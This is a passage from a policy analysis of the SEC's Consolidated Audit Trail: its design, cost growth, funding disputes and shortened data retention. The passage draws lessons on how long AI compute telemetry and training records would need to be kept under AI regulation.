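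The auditor should also deposit a hash of the whole file with the regulator when it closes the file. If the auditor then altered the file before an inspection, as staff at Deloitte's Brazilian firm did, the file would no longer match the hash. The hash would not reveal a false date entered before the file closed, so approvals would need time stamps from a system the audit team does not control.

Rule 2-06 can define workpapers briefly because it relies on auditing standards that already describe what a financial audit involves. Until auditors of training runs have comparable standards, a compute rule would itself have to list what the workpapers must contain.

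## What does the Consolidated Audit Trail record, and why did it cost so much?

On 6 May 2010, US share indices lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, then recovered most of it. In *Statement On CAT Funding* (2023), Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, recalled that regulators had no consolidated record of the orders behind this "flash crash". The SEC and the futures regulator took nearly five months to publish their account of it.

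The SEC's answer was the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which puts the order records of every broker and exchange into one database.

### The earlier audit trails

The SEC describes the older methods in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). For decades, investigators sent brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper. An electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s, but investigators still had to know which firms and securities to ask about.

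Two legal settlements led to better records. The first, in 1996, led FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System, which tracked orders in Nasdaq shares and later in all listed shares. The second, in 2000, led the options exchanges to build a similar system for options. Anyone following a trader across both markets had to merge data from the two systems with records from individual exchanges, and the records often had no identifier in common.

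The SEC proposed Rule 613 less than three weeks after the crash and adopted it in July 2012. The rule required the self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which are the exchanges and FINRA, to design and run a single audit trail together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The SROs first hired Thesys to build the system, then replaced it in 2019 with FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary. The SROs told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete, 14 years after the crash.

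An AI regulator that started a similar project in 2027 and took as long would finish in 2041. It would do better to start with a few types of records from the largest cloud providers.

### How the system rebuilds an order

Brokers and exchanges file a report each time they receive, change, cancel, route or execute an order. Each report includes what happened, when, in which security, at what price and for how many shares, along with a code for the customer.

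The times are useful only if the firms' clocks agree. Brokers must keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Two clocks can comply and still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone cannot always show which of two firms acted first. A compute rule could allow much larger errors. If a developer split a month-long training run between two cloud providers, clocks a few seconds apart would still show that the two halves ran at the same time.

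FINRA CAT checks each report for errors, then links the events using what the exchanges' plan calls a "daisy chain". Each firm assigns its own identifier to the order. When a broker routes the order, both the broker and the recipient report the routed order's identifier. FINRA CAT uses it to join their records, then gives the whole chain a single number.

Take the customer from the earlier sections, whose broker received her order for 100 shares at 10:02 on Monday 1 March 2027 but did not send it for execution until 10:47. With simplified identifiers, the reports would look like this:

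| Time | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00.000 | Broker receives the order | Broker | B17 |
| 10:47:00.000 | Broker routes the order to an exchange | Broker | B17, R5 |
| 10:47:00.012 | Exchange accepts the order | Exchange | R5, X9 |
| 10:47:00.013 | Exchange executes the order | Exchange | X9 |

R5 connects the broker's records to the exchange's. The two firms must report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the system checks the reports and returns any errors to the firms by noon. After the firms correct them, regulators get the final linked version on Tuesday 9 March, six trading days after the order, compared with eight under the old FINRA system.

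The database would also expose the manager who changed the order ticket on 14 April to show that the order arrived at 10:44. The CAT would already have held the original time of 10:02 for six weeks, and nobody at the firm could edit that record unnoticed. A manager who changed the ticket before the firm reported the order the next morning might succeed, because the firm could then report 10:44, and the exchange's records would prove only that the order reached the exchange at 10:47.

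The daisy chain would be harder to copy for AI chips. Brokers and exchanges pass orders to each other, so both sides of each handoff can report it. Two cloud providers that each host half of a training run may have no dealings with each other, and they would give their halves unrelated job numbers. A regulator would need another way to link the halves, such as a common customer identifier or a record of heavy traffic between the two sites. A developer could defeat the identifier by using a different shell company at each provider, but would find it harder to avoid the traffic record.

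### Linking on request

Until recently, FINRA CAT linked most orders twice, producing a provisional version the day after the trade and a final version after corrections. The exchanges told the SEC that they used only the final version. In its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the SEC agreed to end the daily provisional version, which will save an estimated $2 million to $3 million a year. Regulators can still request a provisional version, usually within 14 hours, for about $8,000 to $12,000 per request.

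A request on each of the year's 252 trading days would cost $2 million to $3 million, so the saving depends on how rarely regulators make requests. After a crash like the one in 2010, they would have to wait some hours for the linked data, although they could look at the unlinked data in the meantime. A compute regulator could similarly require providers to store records of declared operations and metered chip-hours, but compare the two only for customers it selects.

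### Mistakes and fines

FINRA and the exchanges can punish firms that report late or inaccurately. In 2024 FINRA fined Citadel Securities $1 million for misreporting about 42 billion order events. Citadel Securities is one of the largest market makers, which are firms that continually offer to buy and sell. A single coding fault in a firm's reporting software can affect every order until somebody fixes it, so errors can number in the billions.

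The fine comes to about 2.4 cents per thousand events, whereas J.P. Morgan Securities paid about nine cents for each message it deleted. Counting bad records is a poor way to set penalties for automated systems. For chip telemetry, a regulator could instead consider how long the fault lasted, whether the operator should have noticed it, and whether it hid anything important.

The current rules also set maximum error rates for the system as a whole and for individual firms. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to replace these thresholds with a duty to correct past reports and to have written procedures for finding errors, which each firm would review at least once a year. The thresholds are easy for an inspector to apply, but a firm that stays below its limit has little reason to fix the remaining errors. Written procedures may encourage more corrections, but an inspector can find it hard to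 prove that they are inadequate. The SEC saw the same problem when it refused to replace WORM with "appropriate systems and controls". A compute rule could combine a numerical limit on missing readings with a duty to repair gaps even when the total is below that limit.

### What regulators have gained

The best-known study to use CAT data is the SEC staff's 2021 report on GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price soared that January as small investors bought in. The staff found that only a small part of the buying came from short sellers, who had bet on a fall and had to buy shares to limit their losses. Many people had believed that these purchases were the main cause of the rise. The staff also found that the number of accounts trading the stock in a day rose from about 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Investigators using blue sheets would have had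 to collect such figures broker by broker.

The SEC has also used the data in enforcement. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, which involved trading ahead of large orders that were about to move the price. The SEC brought that case in December 2022 against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, whom he allegedly tipped off about his employer's orders. Each man's trades could look innocent alone, but investigators can see the pattern when they line up Williams's trades with the asset manager's orders, which went through different brokers.

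Gensler added that the SEC had used the data to analyse insider trading and to prepare several proposed rules. The exchanges and FINRA use it for their own surveillance, and no other source gives regulators order-level information across all the markets.

These are good examples, but they don't show that the benefits exceed the cost. The SEC has not published a count of the cases it could only have brought with the system, or an estimate of the misconduct the system deters. In the concept release, the SEC asked whether the CAT was necessary. It concluded in November 2026 that the CAT was necessary, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

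The CAT also hasn't replaced all the systems it was meant to. FINRA retired its order audit trail in September 2021, but electronic blue sheets remain in use, partly because the SEC has removed customers' names and other personal details from the CAT. Regulators who want to know who is behind a suspicious account must still ask the broker.

### From $56 million to $249 million

In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than four times that.

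| Estimate or budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | $249 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May 2025 | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November 2025 | $188 million |
| 2026 budget | $156 million |

Cloud hosting accounts for $122 million of the $188 million budget. Another $54 million goes to FINRA CAT for running the system, which leaves about $12 million for administration and everything else. Roughly a third of the cloud fees pay for something other than the live system, presumably mostly testing and development. None of these budgets includes what brokers spend on their own reporting software and staff.

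In his *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model* (2023), SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda quoted a comment letter that put annual increases in the audit trail's operating costs at 73.2%, 27.3% and 27.0%. Compounded, these increases bring annual operating costs to 2.8 times their level three years earlier. Uyeda warned that total spending on the system might soon approach a billion dollars.

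The cloud hosting bill, however, hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, even though the amount of data grew by 41%. CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database, supplied the figures in the first two columns below. The third column is their ratio.

| Year | Cloud fees | Events | Cloud cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $136 million | 109 trillion | $1.25 |
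| 2023 | $128 million | 116 trillion | $1.10 |
| 2024 | $135 million | 154 trillion | $0.88 |

The cost of handling each event therefore fell by 30% in two years. CAT LLC credits improvements that it and FINRA CAT made to the system. It may also have got lower prices as its business grew, since its estimates account for discounts from its cloud provider.

The system costs less per record than the original plan implied. The exchanges expected it to process 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. At $55.8 million, that would have been $3.82 per million records. The first 2025 budget, divided by the 154 trillion events of 2024, comes to $1.62 per million, including both administration and cloud fees. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not define a record in the same way, but it suggests that the SEC badly underestimated the volume and somewhat overestimated the cost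 of handling each record.

The 2016 plan underestimated storage by even more. It allowed for about 29 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but later projections reached 820 to 830 petabytes, around 28 times as much. The number of events in 2024 was only about ten times the plan's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from keeping several versions of the same data, since the system stores firms' original submissions, the messages it sends back to them, and intermediate results as well as the final linked records.

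### The flood of options quotes

Much of the unexpected volume came from market makers in options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. A single type of share may have thousands of different options. With 20 expiry dates and 50 prices, for instance, there are 1,000 options to buy and 1,000 to sell. When the share price moves by a cent, a market maker may have to revise its quotes for many of these 2,000 options on every exchange where it trades them.

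SEC staff found that the median number of options quotes per day in the public feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The 2025 figure for that feed alone was about four times the number of daily records the plan had expected from the whole market.

Most of these quotes never lead to a trade, and market makers replace them almost at once. In December 2024 the SEC decided that regulators didn't need the quotes linked into order histories, and allowed FINRA CAT to process and store them more cheaply. CAT LLC had estimated that this and other changes in the same amendment would save roughly $20 million in the first year; it later raised the estimate to $30 million. The SEC could probably have made this change years earlier if it had compared the cost of each kind of data with how often investigators used it.

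A compute regulator would have more control over the number of records than the SEC did, because it could decide how often chips report, while traders decide how often to change their quotes. Hourly readings from 100,000 chips would come to 876 million a year, and readings every second from the same chips doing the same work would come to about 3.2 trillion. The number of chips would still grow, and so might the list of things each chip reports. A rule could set a maximum number of records per chip and require a review before anyone raises it.

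Shifting work away from the central database doesn't always save money overall. In 2025, CAT LLC drew up changes that would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year. It withdrew some of them before filing because SIFMA and another industry group said those changes would raise brokers' compliance costs. The version it filed, which included a shorter retention period, would save an estimated $55 million to $73 million. A cloud provider asked to summarise its telemetry before sending it might also complain, with some justification, that the work would raise its costs.

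### Who decided and who paid

Nobody had both the power to cut the system's costs and a strong reason to do so, because the SEC set its requirements, the exchanges and FINRA controlled its budget, and brokers expected to pay most of the bill.

Each exchange has one vote on the operating committee, even if the same company owns several exchanges. In March 2026, the SEC listed 27 owners of the system, 17 of which belonged to Cboe, Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange's group. Brokers sit on an advisory committee. Critics argue that this arrangement gives a few exchange groups too much influence over the budget and design, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames flaws in the system's funding and governance for "insular decision making" and significant cost overruns.

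The exchanges reduced the cost per event, and CAT LLC told the SEC that it could not make larger savings without the agency's approval because the plan required so much storage and processing. The savings of 2025 and 2026 support this explanation, since they came after the SEC decided to relax those requirements. But the exchanges wrote the plan that the SEC approved in 2016.

Under the original funding plan, exchanges would have paid according to their market share and brokers according to the number of messages they sent. In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula based instead on the number of shares traded. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA would each pay a third of the fee. On a budget of $188 million, each group would owe about $63 million.

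The new formula charges for trades, although the number of messages, such as quotes, drives the cost. A market maker that sends a million quotes and completes one small trade pays only for the trade. Uyeda, who voted against the formula, asked whether it gave people the right incentives to control costs. A charge per message would have given market makers a reason to send fewer quotes, but they might also have offered investors worse prices. The choice would be easier for AI chips, because a fee per chip would be simple to calculate and would roughly follow the cost of the records.

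The American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, and Citadel Securities challenged the formula in court. They objected that the exchanges could pass their third on to brokers, who could end up paying for everything. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the SEC's order. It held that the SEC hadn't properly justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share, and that the agency had relied on a 2016 economic analysis although costs had since risen far above its estimates.

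CAT LLC proposed a revised version that September, again based on shares traded, and the SEC approved it on 16 March 2026. Eight days later, the American Securities Association and others again challenged it in the Eleventh Circuit. A Federal Register (2026) notice sets out a fee on brokers to recover the budgeted costs of May to December 2026, and FINRA (2026) filed for another to recover costs from before 2022 that brokers had not yet been charged. Some brokers will therefore pay in 2026 for work done before 2022, when the system was still years from completion and they had no vote on it.

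### The SEC's proposal to take over

The SEC published its concept release, a document an agency uses to seek comments before it proposes a rule, on 16 April 2026. The SEC asked about nearly every part of the system, including whether the SEC should own the CAT and pay for it with money that Congress appropriates. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX, another exchange operator, all supported funding it that way, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Brokers and exchanges had fought for years over how to divide the bill, which is probably why both wanted Congress to fund the system.

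On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613 and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses. The SEC would acquire the existing system instead of building a new one, and it expects that firms could keep their current formats. The proposal would also apply some of the clock requirements to exchanges for the first time.

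Firms would have to keep records of what they reported for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, as brokers must with order tickets. These records would give investigators a second copy to compare with the central database, which could help them tell whether an error began at the firm or in the SEC's system.

The SEC would then have to pay for the data it demands, which should make it more careful about what it asks for. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the plan would make the system "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs". The SEC says earlier changes have cut projected operating costs by more than $100 million a year. The 2026 budget is only $93 million lower than the first 2025 budget, so the SEC is presumably also counting savings from the March 2026 amendment, which came after the 2026 budget.

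The industry would still pay for the system after the change, because the SEC recovers its appropriations through Section 31 fees on securities sales. The exchanges pay these fees and will probably pass them on to their members and investors. National Law Review notes that the SEC acknowledges this in its release. The main differences would be that Congress would review the amount and that brokers and exchanges would no longer need to argue over a separate formula.

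Relying on appropriations is also risky, because Congress could give the SEC less than the system needs, and the agency would have to cut either the CAT or something else. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said the SEC must secure the money before it takes control. A shortfall is a real possibility because the CAT has determined opponents. CNA notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy plan to which Atkins contributed, called for abolishing the database. An AI regulator would face the same choice between fees from the companies it watches and money from a legislature that may lose interest.

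The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. The SEC has not given a date for a final rule, and Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027. Until then, the exchanges and FINRA own the system, and the court case over who pays for it continues.

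## Why was the audit trail's retention cut from six years to three?

The SEC shortened the retention period to save money on storage. By September 2025, storage accounted for about 40% of the Consolidated Audit Trail's monthly cloud fees. The system was then less than five years old and its plan required it to keep data for six years, so storage costs would have kept rising for at least another year even if trading had stopped growing.

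### Two cuts in six months

Rule 613 required the consolidated audit trail (CAT) to keep its records for at least five years, in a form that regulators could search without the operator's help. The exchanges' plan raised this to six years. Rule 17a-1 also requires the exchanges and FINRA to keep their own business records for five years, and it covers the CAT because they own it.

The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2025), issued on 30 September, let the exchanges and FINRA move CAT data to cold storage after three years and delete it after five. Regulators would have to ask a help desk to restore a file from cold storage before they could search it. On 27 March 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) let the exchanges and FINRA delete the data after three years instead.

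| Data | Original plan | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most order and trade data | Six years, searchable | Five years, with cold storage allowed after three | Three years, searchable |
| Market makers' options quotes | Six years | One year | Six months |
| Options price data from the public feed | Six years | Five years, with cold storage allowed after three | Six months |
| Interim data (versions processed before the final linked one) | Six years, with cold storage allowed after 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |

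The 2026 budget was based on the first order taking effect at the end of March 2026, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. The SEC therefore approved deletion before regulators could have had much experience retrieving old records from cold storage.

The shortest periods are well justified. The exchanges told the SEC that in nearly five years nobody had used interim data more than 15 days old. Options price data accounted for a quarter of storage costs, and the exchanges can get it elsewhere. Market makers' quotes make up about 98% of the events that options exchanges report. The SEC had said these quotes have substantial regulatory value, but it expected regulators to need them less after a year. The options exchanges must still keep their own copies for five years.

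These three classes also produce most of the savings. CAT LLC estimated that the new storage rules would save $23.5 million to $32 million a year. About $15 million to $20 million of that comes from the three classes. The rest comes from deleting everything else after three years, a change the SEC had much less evidence to support.

### How often regulators used the old data

CAT LLC's main evidence was a count of requests made through DIVER, an online tool that lets regulators search with preset criteria. From January to November 2025, 750 of 38,028 requests (2%), or about 68 a month, concerned trades more than three years old.

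Regulators can also search the database without DIVER, by writing their own queries in a tool called BDSQL or extracting data in bulk with one called Direct Read. Both require programming skills, so their users are more likely to be analysts working on large projects, such as economists comparing several years of trading. A single bulk extract could contain more old records than all 750 DIVER requests. The SEC's 2025 order requires the operator to continue its existing logging of both tools, so CAT LLC could presumably have counted their use too, but the SEC cites no such figures in its 2026 order.

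The database also held less old data in 2025 than it would have later. In January it went back a little over four years, so it held roughly 15 months of trades more than three years old. By November it held about two years of them, while a full six-year database would hold three. If requests for old data rose in proportion to the amount held, their share would still be less than 4%.

An AI regulator could make a worse mistake if it judged the need for old compute records by past requests to a new archive. Nobody could have requested a three-year-old record from a two-year-old archive, so the regulator might conclude that nobody would ever need one.

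Counting requests also gives a routine check the same weight as a request that decides a fraud case. The SEC does not report what the 750 requests were for, but it says its staff use data more than three years old in examinations, enforcement and economic analysis. CAT LLC said the exchanges and FINRA did not generally expect to need such data for their own regulatory work. But they help pay for the storage, which gave them a reason to favour deletion.

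Supporters of longer retention lack good evidence too. The case CNA mentions, over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, can't have depended on old CAT data, because the SEC brought it in December 2022, when the database was only about two years old. Nobody seems to have published a case that would have failed without CAT data from the fourth or fifth year. The usage figures show that regulators rarely asked for old data through DIVER, but there is no good estimate of what the data were worth when they did.

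### What deletion saves beyond cold storage

CAT LLC estimated that deleting data after three years would save $8.8 million to $12 million a year compared with the original plan. The SEC's March 2026 action saved less than that, because its earlier order had already allowed cold storage.

| Treatment of data more than three years old | Estimated annual saving |
|---|---|
| Delete it | $8.8 million to $12 million |
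| Move it to cold storage until it is five years old | $7.2 million to $9.8 million |
| Difference | $1.6 million to $2.2 million |

Cold storage would therefore have achieved about 82% of the saving without losing any data less than five years old. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group, had earlier estimated that deletion would save $2.0 million to $2.8 million more than cold storage. That extra saving is 1.3–1.8% of the $156 million budget for 2026, or 1.0–1.4% by CAT LLC's figures.

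The SEC (2026) estimated that the March 2026 changes would together save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Of that, $19.4 million to $24.1 million went beyond the relief it had granted in September. Choosing deletion over cold storage accounts for less than a tenth of this additional saving.

All these figures are uncertain. In September 2025 the SEC expected its new storage rules to save $11 million to $15 million a year. By March 2026 CAT LLC estimated that the same rules would save $17.2 million to $23.4 million. That increase is about four times the cost difference between deleting data and keeping it in cold storage. The cost difference would also grow with trading volume, but even doubled, it would be less than 3% of the 2026 budget.

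A public comment signed Making Markets Transparent Legitimate & Principled (2026) argued that deletion was unnecessary because cold storage was cheap. It gave Amazon's list prices for storing a petabyte as $276,000 a year in standard storage and $11,880 in the coldest tier, a saving of 96%. The comparison exaggerates what the CAT could save, because the system already moves a file to a cheaper tier when no regulator has read it for 30 days, and to an even cheaper one after 90. Most of the old data had presumably left standard storage already. The comment also gave a discounted price of about $990 a year, which is exactly one-twelfth of $11,880 and may be the monthly list price mislabelled. However, CAT LLC's own estimates support the comment's basic point.

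The SEC rejected a similar saving in the same order. CAT LLC had asked to stop linking late and corrected reports to the rest of a trading order's history, which would have saved an extra $1.5 million to $2 million a year. Only 0.07% of events needed this linking. The SEC refused because missing links could distort an analysis of the market, and it did not think the saving was large enough. Although late reports affect recent data, which regulators use most, it is hard to see why saving about $2 million a year justified deleting every record after three years but not leaving a few unlinked.

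At the 2025 rate, regulators would make about 820 DIVER requests a year for trades more than three years old. The shorter retention period saves the cost of keeping the older data in cold storage, which would be roughly $2,000 to $2,700 per request, plus the cost of restoring files. That would be expensive for a routine check, but cheap if one request in a hundred helped to prove a serious fraud.

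### Cases that outlast the records

The strongest objection to a three-year period is that the authorities can bring a case for much longer. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty under 28 U.S.C. 2462 (misprinted as title 29 in the SEC's order). The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five years start when the fraud occurs, even if nobody discovers it until later.

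Some limitation periods are longer still. Under 18 U.S.C. 3301, prosecutors have six years to charge someone with securities fraud. The SEC can also seek disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. Since 2021, the Securities Exchange Act has given the SEC ten years to seek disgorgement for violations that involve intent or recklessness, and five for most others.

The CAT should keep its data for at least five years by the standard Senator Leahy applied to auditors' workpapers. In March 2026 the SEC acknowledged the five-year period for fraud and accepted that regulators would therefore need trading data more than three years old. It said regulators could download data before the system deleted it, or ask exchanges and brokers for their records.

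Downloading works well once an investigation has begun, because staff who open a case in the second year can copy the relevant orders and keep them until the trial. Downloading doesn't help with a fraud that nobody suspects until the fourth year, unless regulators have been copying everything. In that case, they would be paying to store the data themselves, which would offset part of the CAT's savings.

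Some copies will outlast the three-year period. For example, the SEC's exemption does not cover copies of CAT data that an exchange has used in its own surveillance system, so the exchange must still keep them for five years. But an exchange would normally have such copies only of the data it needed for that surveillance.

### What the firms will still have

The SEC's second alternative, asking the firms, has a more serious weakness. Brokers have to keep the information they report to the CAT for only the three years required by paragraph (b) of Rule 17a-4, so a broker may destroy its copy at about the same time the CAT's copy is deleted.

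Consider the customer whose broker received her order at 10:02 on 1 March 2027 but did not send it to an exchange until 10:47. Suppose the delay was part of a deliberate fraud. These are the relevant dates, taking the limitation periods from the day of the order:

| Date | Records | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | Broker may destroy the order ticket; CAT may delete the order's history | |
| 1 March 2032 | Exchange may destroy its own record of the order | SEC's time to seek a civil penalty ends |
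| 1 March 2033 | Broker may destroy the blotter entry | Prosecutors' time to charge securities fraud ends |
| 1 March 2037 | | SEC's time to seek disgorgement ends |

Between March 2030 and March 2032, the SEC could still seek a penalty, but the broker and the CAT might both have lawfully discarded the record of when the order arrived. The exchange's record would show only that the order reached it at 10:47, and the blotter need not show the time. Unless the customer had kept her email, there might be no evidence of the 45-minute delay.

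The alternative works better for other kinds of misconduct. In the fifth year, for example, brokers' blotters would still show which accounts bought a company's shares before a takeover. Exchanges keep their records, including cancelled orders, for five years, so an investigator could use them to look for spoofing, which is placing orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders about demand. But the investigator would have to match records from several firms and exchanges, which the CAT was built to avoid.

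The SEC described the remaining sources as "slightly less" efficient. That seems fair for market makers' quotes, which the exchanges hold for five years, but not for details that only a broker recorded.

If an AI regulator wanted cloud providers' own files to back up a central archive, it would have to require the providers to keep those files longer than the archive keeps its records.

### Who would bear the cost

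The brokers' groups supported cheaper storage but worried that deleting data would shift some of the cost to their members. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment to the NMS Plan Governing the CAT* (2026), SIFMA welcomed the amendment as a positive step on costs but warned that there would be no net saving if regulators sent brokers more requests for old data or retained the electronic blue sheets to fill the gap. The association asked the SEC to consider keeping the data in cold storage instead, with a reasonable delay for retrieval.

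FIF accepted deletion as long as it did not delay the retirement of blue sheets or materially increase blue-sheet or similar requests. FIF also asked the SEC to confirm that brokers would not have to keep CAT data for more than three years.

The SEC replied that it did not expect a significant increase in requests, and that the savings would justify any increase. It counted the amendment's whole saving, although cold storage would have produced most of the saving on old data without sending anyone to the brokers. The SEC also refused FIF's request for an exemption as unnecessary, because the amendment did not change brokers' duties under Rule 17a-4. That answer is legally sound, but it confirms that brokers may no longer have the records regulators are supposed to request from them.

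The SEC may well be right that few extra requests will follow, because an investigator may run dozens of searches for one case, so 820 searches could become far fewer requests to firms. But a regulator might have to ask several brokers for records to replace one search of the CAT. The $2,000 to $2,700 saved per old DIVER request would pay for about 25 to 35 hours of a compliance clerk's time at the SEC's rate of $78 an hour, and requests to several brokers could use up those hours quickly.

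Brokers must keep the underlying information for three years, but FIF said it was unclear whether they must also keep copies of the reports they send to the CAT. The SEC did not settle the question and left further guidance to CAT LLC. A report can differ from the underlying information if the broker's reporting software makes a mistake. Drafters of a compute rule could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether a provider must keep its telemetry, the report it made from the telemetry, or both.

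Criticism also came from outside the industry. Schiffrin of Better Markets told FTF News that "the ultimate casualty will continue to be investor protection." The SEC declined to comment on his remarks.

The minimum retention period for brokers' records under proposed Rule 17a-26 is also three years, according to National Law Review, so brokers could still discard order details two years before the SEC's deadline to seek a penalty. The SEC could close this gap by requiring brokers to keep these details for five years, which would add to their costs, or by keeping its own copy in cold storage for about $2 million a year.

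## How long should compute records be kept, and what would it cost?

Retention periods in current AI rules range from six months to ten years. The rules mostly cover documents about how a model works and how its developer tested it. An EU code also covers summaries of individual runs, but none of the rules in the table below requires anyone to keep chip telemetry or checkpoints.

### Periods in AI law

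| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | Six months | None stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation, quality-management documents and conformity decisions for high-risk systems | Ten years | System goes on the market or into service |
| EU general-purpose AI code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | Ten years | Model goes on the market |
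| EU general-purpose AI code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | Ten years | Model goes on the market |
| EU general-purpose AI code, safety chapter | Information about serious incidents | Five years | The incident or its documentation, whichever is later |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | Five years | None stated |

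The EU has postponed both of the AI Act's duties in the table. *Article 18* and the six-month duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Six months is only a minimum. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the compliance guide *Record-Keeping*. The guide notes that the Act doesn't list the data to log. The logs must help people spot risks, substantial changes to the system and faults in its operation. A hiring tool's log might show which applications the tool scored and when, but it need not show which chips the tool ran on.

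The closest thing to a retention rule for compute records is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's documentation form contains a summary of the training run as a whole, including its length, the chip-days for each type of chip, the total number of operations, the energy used and the method of measurement.

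The form could not replace telemetry, partly because developers need only report chip-days to one significant figure. In the first section's example, the developer declared 21.6 million chip-hours, or 900,000 chip-days, while the meters counted 30 million chip-hours, or 1.25 million chip-days. Rounded to one significant figure, these become 900,000 and 1 million, so an inspector comparing them would see a gap of 100,000 chip-days instead of the actual 350,000.

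The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, reproduced by AGORA) also requires signatories to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". It doesn't mention deliberate alterations, which are the main reason the SEC regulates how broker-dealers store their records. Another weakness is that the ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, so it never starts for a model that the developer abandons before release or uses only for its own research.

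*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter for developers of the most advanced models, sets rules for reporting incidents and keeping records of them. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer has five days from learning of its model's involvement to send the authorities an initial report. Its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. If an incident happens in March 2028 and the developer documents it in May, the developer must keep the information for five years, until May 2033. This requirement covers only what the developer gathers for its reports, so it would not preserve telemetry from the model's training that the developer had already deleted.

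Under California's SB 53, a developer that publishes a safety document with passages removed must keep the full version for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a developer to keep its safety protocol and test results for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward. New York has since amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

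Several of these rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Without telemetry, an inspector would struggle to check whether a run exceeded either threshold. At full utilization, the 10,000 chips in the example could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the developer could claim to be below the EU threshold by reporting utilization under 13%.

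### A minimum period

A record has to last until somebody could notice a violation, and then until the authorities have investigated it and brought a case. For a record made on the first day of a training run, this gives:

Minimum period = training time + wait for release + wait for the next audit + investigation

Suppose a developer breaks a rule during a four-month training run and releases the model six months later. An auditor finds the violation at the next audit, up to 12 months after release, and the authorities take another 12 months to investigate and bring a case, for a total of up to 34 months.

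| Event | Date | Months since the first log |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | 1 January 2027 | 0 |
| Training ends | 1 May 2027 | 4 |
| Developer releases the model | 1 November 2027 | 10 |
| Auditor finds the violation | 1 November 2028 | 22 |
| Authorities bring a case | 1 November 2029 | 34 |

The AI Act's six-month retention period would be too short to help here. If it ran from each record's creation, the developer could delete the first logs in July 2027, four months before release, and the last training logs on the day of release, leaving nothing for the auditor to find a year later.

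The next table shows how long after the authorities bring their case the developer could first lawfully delete the first log. A negative number means the developer could delete the log before the authorities bring their case.

| Retention period | From the log's creation | From the end of training | From release | From the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | −28 months | −24 months | −18 months | −6 months |
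| Three years | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Six years | 38 months | 42 months | 48 months | 60 months |
| Seven years | 50 months | 54 months | 60 months | 72 months |

Three years from creation, the period for most broker-dealer and CAT order data, is long enough with two months to spare. That margin is thin because all four assumptions are guesses. If the developer waited nine months to release the model instead of six, the case would come a month after the developer could delete the first log. If audits took place every two years, or the investigation took two years, the period would be ten months too short.

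Starting the three years at release adds ten months at the most useful point, since it also covers a developer that delays release. If the developer hasn't released the model by some deadline, the period could run from the end of training instead. Counting from the audit gives the most protection, but a developer that put off its audit would have to keep its records indefinitely. That may be good, because it would give the developer a reason to schedule the audit.

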